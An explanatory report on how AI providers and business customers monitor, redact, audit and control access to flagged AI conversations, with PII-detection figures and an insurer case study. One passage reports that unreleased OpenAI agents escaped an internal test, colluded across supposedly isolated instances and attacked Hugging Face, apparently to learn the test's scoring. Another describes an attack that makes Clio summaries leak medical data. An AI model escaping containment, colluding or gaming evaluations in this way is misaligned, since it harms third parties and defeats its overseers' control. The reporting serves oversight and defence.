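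Anthropic has also left important questions open. In September, it didn't disclose how long a period its software examines at once, and Help Net Security noted that an attacker could exploit a short window by spreading the work out over time. Anthropic also didn't explain in the announcement what it will do if a customer ignores an alert. Neither company made clear in its announcement whether its software can connect activity across different customers' storage. If it can't, an attacker using credentials stolen from five customers might appear as five separate, smaller incidents.

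#### How far the two systems have come

Anthropic's system is easier to assess because eligible customers can now use it. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry service is still to come. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated it in private tests. According to the sign-up page, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, completing the form did not guarantee access. More than 100 customers helped with the design, but they were mostly large organisations that chose to take part, so their approval is weak evidence that a small insurer could manage the work.

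The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI tested its system with early customers including Microsoft and Databricks. The rollout began in September, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*. It is unclear how many customers use the system. The system doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans.

Even with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's computers have to read a prompt to answer it. Private Inference would do this work inside isolated hardware that the company can't look into. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, says OpenAI introduced it on 29 September. The hardware can also produce evidence of which software it is running (attestation), so customers could verify part of the privacy promise themselves. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a small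 group of customers. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the testers, a launch date or the price.

Attestation would resolve some of Gogia's doubts about verification. It can show that the approved software is running and that employees can't access the system, but not that the software recognises misuse correctly. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology offers stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Someone usually wants to look at the content in these situations.

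### Microsoft and Google: exemption by application or contract

Microsoft and Google had already found ways to keep their employees from reading some customers' conversations. Microsoft calls its opt-out from human review "modified abuse monitoring". Customers must apply for it, and if Microsoft approves, it also stops storing their prompts and answers for abuse monitoring.

Customers can check in Microsoft's management portal that the storage is off. If it is, the portal shows a setting named "ContentLogging" with the value "false"; otherwise, the setting doesn't appear. This helps catch a mistake in the customer's account, but the customer still has to trust Microsoft's report of what its system does.

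Modified abuse monitoring probably has the same weakness as ordinary zero retention. If Microsoft examines text only as it passes through, it can't go back to an earlier conversation that looks suspicious in light of a later one. Microsoft looks for "recurring" abuse, so it must keep count of something, but a count of bad requests won't help much when every request looks innocent.

Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement get the exemption, but Google may still log their prompts and answers for up to 30 days when they use its restricted frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). The logs stay inside the customer's environment, where software checks them for suspicious patterns, but Google's staff have no right to read them.

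Google describes this arrangement as consistent with zero retention, even though a log exists. The customer can't encrypt the log with its own keys, so a log in the customer's environment is not necessarily under the customer's control. Who controls the encryption keys therefore matters as well as where the log is stored.

Google lists no similar contract exemption for the most capable Claude and GPT models on its platform. Customers can avoid the logging only if the model's developer offers zero retention and approves the project. An insurer that negotiated a Master Agreement to keep Google's staff out of its conversations could lose that protection by switching to one of these models.

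| Arrangement | Where the content sits | Who holds the keys | What the provider learns from a flag | Who can read the flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company | The host, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The content, if a reviewer opens it | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Private Safety Processing | On the customer's systems, or encrypted on OpenAI's | The customer | Category and severity | The customer |
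| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer | An alert and metadata | The customer |
| Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring | Microsoft stores none for this purpose | Not applicable | Signs of severe or recurring abuse | The customer, if it keeps its own log |
| Google's restricted frontier model under a Master Agreement | In the customer's Google Cloud environment | Google | Results of automated analysis | The customer, if it keeps its own log |

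### What the provider and the customer each know

A provider that retains content can compare conversations from thousands of customers. If the same unusual series of prompts appears at a bank in Madrid and a hospital in Leeds, only the provider can notice. It also knows how its models tend to fail and what earlier attackers tried. But it doesn't know which email addresses a customer has approved, whether the customer's security team scheduled a test, or whether the person asking about a medical file has a legitimate reason to see it.

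The insurer knows these things or can find them out in an hour. It can also compare the conversation with the mail server's records and ask the user what happened. But it can't see other customers' logs, and its staff may never have dealt with a serious attack through an AI model.

The provider and the customer also have different interests. A provider wants to stop criminals from using its service, but it doesn't want to lose a large customer over a doubtful case. When an agent does something wrong, the provider would rather find fault with the customer's instructions, while the customer would rather find fault with the model. A finding of "user error" or "model error" therefore deserves less trust when it comes from the party that benefits from it.

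The strongest reason for customers to do the reading is that they may be the only ones allowed to. Anthropic mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, all of which have rules about who may see them. The customer's staff often already have the clearance and training to read such records. Sending them to the provider could break a confidentiality duty even if the provider's reviewer did nothing wrong.

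Customer review also avoids part of the legal problem with the provider's role. If no one at the provider reads the insurer's conversations, the provider has less need to justify reading them for its own purposes. It may still be a controller for the automated monitoring if it decides what to look for and why.

### When customers judge their own staff

A customer that reviews its own flagged interactions may not want to find a problem. If the insurer's reviewer concludes that an employee leaked a medical letter, the insurer may have to notify a regulator, compensate the colleague and explain itself to the press, all of which it avoids if the reviewer decides that the flag was a false alarm. The reviewer may also work alongside the person who set up the agent.

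How serious this is depends on the case. When a criminal has stolen the insurer's credentials, the insurer is the victim and has every reason to investigate properly. When a junior employee misuses the agent against company policy, the insurer's interests are mixed, but most companies would still want to know. When a senior manager is responsible, or the misconduct makes the company money, internal review is much less reliable. If criminals set up the company, sending them the alert only warns them that they have been noticed.

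The provider's alert gives some protection because both OpenAI and Anthropic learn that their software found something, so a customer can't hide the event by deleting its own copy. A customer that dismisses forty severe alerts in a month would look suspicious even to a provider that can't read the flagged interactions. But the provider would have trouble telling a dishonest customer from an honest one with an unusual business, such as a security firm that routinely tests its clients' defences.

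Combining customer and provider review seems better than either alone. The customer could read the record first, and the provider could then ask for an explanation and, in severe cases, relevant excerpts. OpenAI already lets customers share content voluntarily. If a customer refuses to explain repeated severe alerts, the provider could withdraw access to the most dangerous capabilities without ever opening the customer's logs. This would still sometimes punish innocent customers that have strict secrecy duties, so the provider should do it only for harms serious enough to justify that risk.

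#### The cost of reading

Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer pays its cloud company to store the data, read and write it, and move it out. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the company expects these fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

That estimate leaves out the cost of the reviewers. As Help Net Security warned in September, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. At €3 of a reviewer's time per record, reading the 335 flags left after the insurer's automated review would cost about €1,000 a month. Reading all 5,090 original flags would cost about €15,000. These figures cover only flags from the insurer's own detector, and the provider's alerts would add to them. A Safety Case that covers several long conversations would also take much more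 than five minutes to review.

This adds little work for a large bank with a security team on duty day and night. At a company with twenty employees, the person who receives the alert may also run the office network, and may leave the alert unread over a weekend. Gogia's comment that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it applies most to these smaller customers. Some of them would be safer with a provider that reads flagged records itself, even with some loss of privacy, so customer review is not the better choice for everyone.

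#### A reader for the medical letter

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into a database, but it would probably miss the insurer's misdirected email. The insurer should do the first reading because it can check the address and talk to the user.

The reviewer shouldn't be the user's manager or a member of the team that built the agent. A manager might use what the letter says about the colleague's health, and the builders have a reason to blame the user. Someone from the data protection or security team would be a better choice, provided they don't work with the colleague.

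If the user's request doesn't explain the address, the insurer may need the provider's help to work out why the model chose it. The provider's engineers would need the instructions and the sequence of tool calls but not the letter, so the insurer shouldn't send it.

### What an outside auditor can add

An outside auditor has less to gain from any particular finding, although the company being audited often pays for the audit. The auditor's main weakness is limited access. Auditors usually see only what the company provides, so they are less able to notice that something is missing than an employee who can search the whole log.

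The Hugging Face incident shows why that access needs to include content. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an internal security test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. It reported that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

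An auditor who has only metadata, such as alert categories and severity scores, can confirm that an attack happened and how large it was, but can say much less about why. Two attacks can have the same targets and effects while the agents' messages point to quite different aims, and a company would need a different fix for each.

The incident is a weaker guide to how an auditor should treat customers' logs, because the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI could share their messages without exposing what a customer's employees had typed, though agents that break into another company's systems may copy that company's data into the log. Privacy is harder to protect when an auditor wants to read the insurer's conversations, because they routinely contain strangers' medical details.

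Even a good investigation of this kind can't rule out that the company withheld something. An investigator can compare the records with outside evidence, such as the victim's server logs, and look for gaps in timestamps or numbering. These checks make records harder to hide, but they work best when another organisation has an independent record of the same events. There may be no such record of a private conversation between one user and a chatbot.

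OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees, and cover disputes, conflicts of interest and when the assessors may publish. Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

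On-site access suits sensitive records because assessors can read them without taking copies away. Talking to employees also helps, since someone who works on the monitoring system may know about a log that no one thought to mention. But this is a pilot at the provider about how well the provider's systems work. It doesn't give anyone a right to inspect how the insurer handles its flags.

#### An audit of the insurer's closed cases

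The insurer could use an auditor to address the worry that it is too lenient with itself. The auditor would re-judge a random sample of flags that the insurer's reviewers had dismissed, without seeing the original finding. If the auditor read 60 and disagreed with none, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong dismissals would be about 5%. At five minutes each, this would take five hours, which is little time compared with the review itself.

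The auditor has to draw the sample, because if the insurer picks the 60 cases, a clean result shows only that the insurer can find 60 good ones. The auditor also needs a full list of dismissed flags, which the insurer should compare with the provider's count of alerts where one exists. Anthropic's metadata could be useful because it gives the auditor a figure that the insurer didn't produce.

Some records will be off limits to the auditor, for instance because they contain a lawyer's advice. The insurer should then tell the auditor how many it is withholding and why. Suppose it has 80 dismissed cases and withholds 20. Even if the auditor finds that the other 60 were all rightly dismissed, the insurer could have been wrong about all 20 it withheld, a quarter of the total. An audit report that mentions only the 60 would make the insurer look much better than the evidence justifies.

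The insurer could appoint a second reader who is already cleared to read the withheld cases, such as an outside lawyer for the privileged documents. Paying for one would make sense if the withheld cases included severe flags, or if the insurer withheld far more cases involving managers than cases involving junior staff.

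## Removing personal data before the reviewer opens the record

Software can mask much of the personal data in the insurer's records before anyone reads them. The reviewer then sees a redacted copy, while the original stays in restricted storage in case the copy isn't enough. The software will miss some personal data, though, and may remove details the reviewer needs to judge the case.

### How software finds personal data

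The simplest detectors search for fixed patterns. An email address has an @ sign between a name and a domain, and a payment card number has a limited range of lengths and a final digit that software can check by arithmetic. Pattern matching is fast and gives the same result every time, but plenty of harmless text also fits the patterns. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) ran one set of patterns over the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and used a hand-checked sample to estimate how many matches were real. The estimates imply that 77% of the matches for email addresses were real, compared with 57% for IP addresses and 22% for phone numbers. An insurer's log contains many policy and claim numbers, which software could easily mistake for phone numbers.

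Names are harder to find because almost any word can be a name. Named-entity models learn from labelled examples to recognise the names of people, places and organisations by their form and the words around them. They tend to miss names unlike those in their training examples.

A language model can follow written instructions to list every name, address or account number in a text. It handles spelling mistakes better, but it is slower and more expensive, and its answer is sometimes too badly formatted for other software to use. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI built from a language model, avoids the formatting problem by labelling each piece of the text instead of writing an answer. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so the insurer wouldn't have to send its records to anyone else for masking.

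Working systems often combine these methods, according to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026). *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) reports that a combined system found 60.5% of the personal data in texts from several countries, compared with 43.7% for the language model GPT-4o alone and 36.2% for named-entity models alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the named-entity models, which cover fewer types of data.

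### How much the detectors miss

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested detectors on 100 tidy invented texts and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. The table gives the recall of Presidio, a widely used free tool that combines pattern matching with a named-entity model, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model.

| Identifier | Presidio, tidy text | Presidio, messy text | Qwen, tidy text | Qwen, messy text |
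|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Place | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| US social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Payment card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Date of birth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |

On messy text, 74% of Presidio's detections were correct, compared with 92% of Qwen's. The recall figures are somewhat inflated because any overlap with the identifier counted as a correct detection, even if the tool masked only half of an address.

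Many of Qwen's errors on card numbers came from labelling them as social security numbers. This matters only if the insurer masks one type and leaves the other visible. Qwen also gave unusable answers for 14 of the messy texts, so it detected nothing in them. If redaction fails in this way, the system should keep the record closed instead of showing the reviewer the original.

Larger models probably do better. *PrivacyBench V2.5*, which scores both finding personal data and replacing it convincingly, gives GPT-6 Astra 90.1% and Claude Opus 5 89.9%. The ranking deserves some scepticism because Tonic.ai, which runs the benchmark, also sells the de-identification software that came first. Even that software made mistakes, scoring 95.3%.

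De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* that Privacy Filter had an overall recall of 98% and a precision of 94% on a large set of invented texts. Precision rose to 97% when they disregarded detections that the test's labels had apparently missed. They also ran a harder test on short English sentences, some of which introduced the identifier with a clue, such as "This is my home landline number", while others gave the identifier alone.

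| Identifier | Recall with a clue | Recall without | Precision with a clue | Precision without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 99.4% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Email address | 100% | 96.2% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 31.8% | 99.3% | 92.2% |
| Postal address | 41.4% | 21.4% | 98.9% | 82.1% |
| Date | 89.4% | 22.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Account number | 100% | 79.7% | 89.4% | 75.0% |
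| Password or key | 70.8% | 36.1% | 98.7% | 100% |

People often paste a phone number or a date into a chat without explaining what it is, so the figures for data that appears without context matter in practice.

The definition of personal data can change the results as much as the choice of detector. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared a detector they built at Cisco with three larger ones. They set each detector to raise false alarms for any one type of identifier in at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations. On one benchmark, their detector found 97.6% of card numbers, while the two larger detectors that covered cards found 68.5% and 56.8%. Privacy Filter, one of the larger detectors, found 94.8% of phone numbers, compared with 90.4% for theirs.

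Hsu and Berlin relabelled that benchmark so that a number counted only if the surrounding text showed what it was. Their detector's recall for social security numbers was 92% under the new labels but 24% under the original ones, although the text and the detector's output were the same. The original labels, for example, counted "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that only reminded someone to bring it. The stricter definition makes sense for software that blocks messages, where false alarms are a nuisance. The original labels are arguably better suited to redaction, because a real passport number is just as sensitive when the text doesn't identify it as one.

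Recall also varied by language. On examples that counted under both definitions, the Cisco detector found all instances of three types of number in English but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

Published scores are therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform on the insurer's log. Presidio's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 on Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy texts. On *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio scored 0.14, the highest of the ready-made systems. That benchmark requires tools to mark exactly where each piece of personal data starts and ends, and it includes types of data that Presidio doesn't look for.

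The insurer should test its detector on its own records, such as those reviewers have already read in full. If the detector missed none of 300 identifiers in them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 1%. If the detector does poorly, further training can help. On a set of invented medical and legal questions, Privacy Filter's recall rose from 79.5% to 96.0% after training on a tenth of the training set.

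### How small errors add up

A single missed name can reveal who a record is about, so the insurer needs to know how often a transcript comes out completely clean. If a detector has recall r for each identifier and its errors are independent, the chance that it masks all n identifiers is rⁿ. At 98% recall, a transcript with 20 identifiers is fully clean only 67% of the time:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If the 335 flagged records left after the insurer's automated review each contained 20 identifiers, about 111 of them would still show at least one. The detector would need a recall of about 99.7% to remove every identifier from 95% of such records.

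Complete masking is much less likely for types of data that detectors often miss. Presidio's recall for places in messy text is 45.7%, so the chance that it masks all three place names in a record is about 10%.

In practice, errors are correlated. If a detector doesn't recognise an unusual surname, it will probably miss it every time it appears. More transcripts then come out clean than if errors were independent, but the failures are worse. In the extreme case, 98% of transcripts would be clean and the other 2% would show all 20 identifiers, with the same average number missed. People whose names are rare in the training data would bear most of the risk. Software can reduce this problem by masking every occurrence of a name once it has found one.

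Removing whole passages that the reviewer doesn't need is more reliable. Suppose 16 of the 20 identifiers are in the pasted medical letter. The insurer could replace the letter with a line such as "medical letter about another person, 300 words". The detector would then have only four identifiers to find, and the chance of masking all four would be 92%.

Removing the letter also removes the diagnosis, which a detector of identifiers would leave in place even if it caught every identifier. Neither Privacy Filter's eight categories nor the 12 in Hsu and Berlin's detector include illness.

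### What to put in place of the data

Once software finds an identifier, it can delete it or replace it with a label for its type, a code that stays the same throughout the record, or something less specific.

Suppose the user in the insurer's record writes, "Please forward Maria Novak's letter to Peter Lang in occupational health," and pastes the letter, which begins, "Maria Novak, born 14 March 1981, has multiple sclerosis." The agent then sends the letter to p.lang@fernmail.example, and this part of the log doesn't show where it got the address.

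| Form | What the reviewer sees | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Please forward 's letter to in occupational health. Born, has multiple sclerosis. Sent to . | The general nature of the request | How many people are involved, and whether the email had a recipient at all |
| Typed placeholders | Please forward [PERSON]'s letter to [PERSON] in occupational health. [PERSON], born [DATE], has multiple sclerosis. Sent to [EMAIL]. | The type of each missing item | Which person the letter is about |
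| Consistent pseudonyms | Please forward PERSON_1's letter to PERSON_2 in occupational health. PERSON_1, born DATE_1, has multiple sclerosis. Sent to EMAIL_1. | Who is who throughout the record | Whether EMAIL_1 belongs to PERSON_2 or is outside the company |
| Generalisation | Please forward a colleague's letter to another employee in occupational health. The colleague, who is in her forties, has a neurological condition. Sent to an address outside the company. | The facts that the insurer's rules depend on | The resemblance between the name and the address |

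Deleting personal data is a poor choice when reviewing an agent, because it removes the structure of the event along with the names. Typed placeholders are easy to produce and work for a simple record about one person. They are Privacy Filter's default, although the tool can also use the same "redacted" label for everything it replaces. Consistent pseudonyms are better when several people appear, but they let a reader collect everything the record contains about PERSON_1.

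Some tools replace personal data with realistic substitutes, so that John Smith becomes Alex Doe. *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* notes that this keeps the structure of each sentence. It also makes a real name that the detector missed harder to spot. But realistic substitutes are risky in a misconduct review, because a reviewer might mistake an invented address for the real one and ask a stranger to delete an email they never received.

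None of the four versions preserves everything relevant in the insurer's record. The resemblance between "Peter Lang" and "p.lang" suggests that the agent was at least trying to reach the person the user had named, and the domain shows that the message left the company. Software can check these facts before it masks anything and attach the results to the code, as in "EMAIL_1: outside the company, not on the approved list, resembles the name of PERSON_2". The reviewer then gets most of the evidence without seeing the address. *AudAgent* uses Presidio in a similar way, to label sensitive data by type and track where an agent sends it. A reviewer can learn a lot from a label such as "health data, sent to a third party" without seeing anyone's diagnosis.

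Reviewers need a way to see more than the redacted record, because sometimes the identifier itself is the evidence. If a message threatens [PERSON], the reviewer can't tell whether the target is a neighbour or a character in a novel. A placeholder for a web address can hide that the address imitates a bank's, with one letter changed. [CARD NUMBER] could be a stolen card's number or a dummy number that programmers use for tests. Detectors may not help with such distinctions, because developers have had little to test them on. According to *REDACT* (2026), earlier public benchmarks don't record whether a piece of personal data is real, hypothetical or already partly masked. De Bourcy and colleagues also warn that too much redaction can remove context needed for reviews and audits.

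### Showing the record in stages

One solution is to show the reviewer very little of the record at first and let them ask for more. The table sets out four stages for the insurer's record, and the reviewer must state a reason for each.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | A sufficient reason for opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The agent emailed a health document about a third party to an address outside the company | The flag meets one of the triggers for human review |
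| Redacted excerpt | The request and the email details, with codes for people and one line in place of the letter | The summary doesn't show what the user asked the agent to do |
| Full excerpt | The same lines with the real names and address | The insurer must ask the recipient to delete the letter, or the codes hide a fact that affects the finding |
| Identity | The user's account and the colleague's contact details | Someone has to question the user or notify the colleague |

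A reviewer who requests access should give a specific question as the reason. "Need more context" would justify opening any record, while "can't tell whether the user supplied this address" shows which lines the reviewer needs. The access system can store the reason with the approval.

Even the full excerpt leaves out the letter. If the letter later turned out to contain instructions that the agent had followed, the reviewer would have a reason to open it too.

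Identity comes last because the reviewer can usually judge what happened without knowing who the people are. Hiding names may also make the judgement fairer, since the reviewer can't favour a friend or senior manager without knowing they are involved. But a full excerpt often reveals who someone is before that stage, and a reviewer at a small company may recognise a colleague from the summary. If someone's life is in danger, the reviewer should go straight to the identity and write down the reason afterwards.

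The summary is the weakest stage because a model writes it. If the summary misrepresents the conversation, a reviewer who relies on it alone will repeat the mistake. Closing a case on the summary alone is acceptable when the summary rests on a fact that software can verify, such as the system having blocked the email. Someone should read the redacted excerpts from a small random sample of the other cases closed at this stage.

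Software also shouldn't decide alone what the reviewer needs to see. In *PII-Bench*, Shen (2026) found that current language models detect personal data adequately but are much worse at judging which items matter to a given question, especially when a text involves several people. The insurer's record involves at least three people.

### Why removing names doesn't make a record anonymous

A record can identify someone without containing their name. A job, a town, an unusual hobby and a date may each fit thousands of people but together fit only one. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues via Entity-Aware Evidence Accumulation* (2026), a preprint, points out that such details can build up over a conversation, so a detector that checks one message at a time won't detect the risk.

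Language models can now cheaply work out who someone is from ordinary text, a task that until recently took a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They condensed each user's posts into a description, removed names, handles and other unique identifiers, and gave the result to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 people (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

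These users were probably easier to find than most because they had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. The study also tested people whose identities were meant to stay hidden. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of an AI's interviews with 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The model appears to have identified nine. It named two others wrongly and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain of them.

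The interviews resemble a redacted log more closely, since they are conversations with an AI from which someone had already removed identifying details. But a web search can find the papers scientists publish about their projects, and most of the insurer's users have no similar public record.

Identifying someone from a known list of people is easier still. When Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to a set of LinkedIn profiles, they found 45.1% of the right profiles at 99% precision. An older technique that didn't use language models found 0.1%.

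The insurer's reviewer has a shorter list to search, the staff directory. Suppose the company has 2,000 employees, and the redacted record shows that the patient is a woman in her forties in a department with a tenth of the staff. If half the employees are women and a quarter are in their forties, about 25 people fit that description. If the letter also names a condition that affects one person in 500, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the other 24 has it too. A reviewer who has already heard about the colleague's illness could recognize her without this calculation.

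Models can also infer facts that nobody stated. In Zaman and Garimella's experiment, a model inferred users' countries. A reviewer might therefore learn someone's likely nationality from a record that never mentions it.

Counting the names a tool removes is therefore an incomplete test of redaction. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging tools by how easily someone could re-identify the person from the cleaned text. The insurer could test this on a small scale by asking an employee with no role in the case to try to identify people from a few redacted test records written for the purpose.

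In the meantime, the insurer should protect redacted records as personal data. Coded records are still legally personal data while the insurer holds the key to the codes. Reviewers shouldn't try to identify anyone in a redacted record, or paste the record into an AI tool that can search the web.

### Studying many conversations without reading them

Some questions about a log don't require anyone to read individual records. Clio, the Anthropic tool that exposed gaps in the company's safety classifiers, describes groups of conversations instead. Tamkin and colleagues explain how it works:

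1. A model answers a short question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic calls the answers facets. Software calculates other facets directly, such as the number of messages.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups the conversations that are close together.
3. The system discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
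4. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group from a sample of its contents.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
6. The system arranges the groups from broad topics to narrow ones, and analysts explore them on a map.

The models in steps 1 and 4 have instructions to leave out private information. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces a version of the step 1 instruction, which forbids names, locations, contact details and all other proper nouns, and limits the answer to two sentences. Anthropic also counts information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 staff.

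In the 2024 evaluation, Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into the right broad topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. That is encouraging, but the audit covered far fewer group summaries than conversations. If each group had to contain at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 groups, and finding no private information in 100 groups leaves a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the share of groups that would contain it. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the insurer's million conversations would have cost roughly $490 at 2024 prices.

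*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that Clio is now called Anthropic Insights and that in August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot in which outside researchers use it to study how people use Claude. Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit, in which testers failed to identify any user.

Annamalai and colleagues built a local copy of Clio and filled it with real public chats and invented medical ones. They then added conversations of their own, which made the summaries reveal a targeted person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack required already knowing a few facts about the target, and it worked less often when the log was larger. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how practical the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers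 who know about a planned study and add conversations to influence it.

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, so nobody can prove a limit on what might leak. *Urania* (2025) proposes a system with a provable limit. It uses differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness so that the results barely change whether or not any one person's data are included. This guarantee would be especially valuable if the insurer wanted to publish its results. Clio's approach may be good enough for a small internal study that only the security team sees.

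Group summaries are useful for discovering what kinds of activity a log contains. Clio found a network of automated accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed, and Anthropic banned the accounts. An insurer could use a similar tool to learn that many employees were pasting medical documents into the agent, and then change its training or software.

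The same tool can't be used to establish what happened in the conversation with the medical letter, because it removes the recipient, the wording of the request and the order of events, which are the facts in dispute. It also discards small groups to protect privacy, so with a minimum of 50 it would discard a group made up of the 40 conversations in which the agent used an unapproved address. An accuracy of 94% is fine for estimating how common a topic is, but it means about one conversation in 17 ends up in the wrong group. An insurer that disciplined employees based on these groups would punish some of them for things they hadn't done.

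### Passwords and keys in the log

An organisation that finds a secret in its log, such as a password or an access key (a string that lets one program use another), should revoke it as well as mask it. The agent's provider, a connected tool or another employee may already have a copy.

Secrets are hard to find because they have few features in common. In a collection of software code, Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the text that belonged to secrets, but a quarter of the text it marked did not belong to one. De Bourcy and colleagues say that it can miss new formats and mistake sample passwords or random-looking strings for real secrets. Ordinary chat is probably harder than code, since people write things like "use the same one as last time, with a 7 at the end".

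A reviewer who finds a possible password should never test it by logging in. Logging in with someone else's password can be a crime, and it may give the reviewer access to even more private data. Investigators could also later mistake the reviewer's login for the attacker's. A failed login proves little, because the password may belong to a different system.

The reviewer should tell the owner of the system that the secret seems to belong to. The owner can look the key up in their own records and revoke it without logging in with it. If nobody can tell whether the secret is real, it is usually safest to replace it. Replacing a key that a live service uses can interrupt the service, so the owner may want to install the new key first. But if the old key is already outside the company, the owner should revoke it at once, even if that interrupts the service.

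The owner should then check whether anyone used the secret after it entered the log. To do this, they need to know which secret it was and when it appeared, but the reviewer doesn't have to send them the whole secret. The last four characters are often enough to identify a long, random key. Revealing four characters of a short password could make it easy to guess, so it is better to give the account name instead.

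Some secrets belong to people outside the organisation. If a user pasted the password to a personal email account, the insurer can't change it and should tell the user to do so. If an agent found a password in a document and used it, the reviewer needs to see that the password it used is the one in the document. Replacing the password with the same code in both places, such as SECRET_1, shows this without revealing it.

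## Controlling access and setting how long records are kept

Even if the insurer masks a record well, the original stays in storage, and someone has to be able to open it. The insurer needs a procedure that gives a reviewer access to one record for a short time, and a date for deleting the original.

### An access request from start to finish

Suppose a member of the insurer's data protection team has to review the conversation with the medical letter. The reviewer enters a case number, the conversation's identifier and the question they want to answer. The case number ties the request to an existing flag, complaint or sample, so an employee who is just curious about a colleague has no number to enter. The system should also check that the conversation belongs to that case, because otherwise a reviewer could use any open case to read any record.

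A manager then approves or refuses the request. This works well when requests are rare. If reviewers open 335 flagged records a month, the manager gets about 16 requests every working day and will probably start approving them without much thought. The insurer could approve access to the redacted excerpts for a whole queue at once and decide individually only on requests to see names or attachments.

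A reviewer's permission covers one record and expires, perhaps after an hour. Permanent permissions tend to accumulate as people change jobs, and anyone who steals a reviewer's password can open everything the reviewer could.

The reviewer opens the record on a secure workstation, a computer reserved for sensitive work, with no ordinary email or web browsing. They can retrieve the record only by its identifier, because free search would let them look up a neighbour or a former partner by name. Some investigations need a search, such as the one for other misdirected letters, but software can run it and pass on only the identifiers of the matching conversations.

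The workstation blocks downloads, printing and the clipboard, and it can show the reviewer's name faintly across the text. A reviewer can still photograph the screen, so these measures mainly prevent careless copying and make deliberate leaks easier to trace. Reviewers who write their findings in the same system have one less common reason to copy text out of it.

The system logs who opened which record, when, for which case and with whose approval. Neither the reviewer nor the manager should be able to edit this access log. The review system's administrators shouldn't be able to either, since they may be able to open records without making a request.

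### What Microsoft and Anthropic promise

Microsoft describes most of these steps. Its reviewers use secure workstations to retrieve individual records by request ID, after a team manager approves a "just-in-time" request. They can open only data that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. Microsoft also keeps a data store in each geographical area and separates customers' data within it. It doesn't state how long an approval lasts, whether reviewers can copy text, or who checks the access records.

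Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, an undated product page, describes a feed that shows eligible business customers when an Anthropic employee has viewed their content. Each entry gives the time, the message's identifier, the employee's department and a reason from a fixed list. An employee can view content for a safety review or to investigate an incident that affects the customer. Two other reasons apply when Anthropic keeps content longer than usual, either for an investigation or as evidence for a child safety report.

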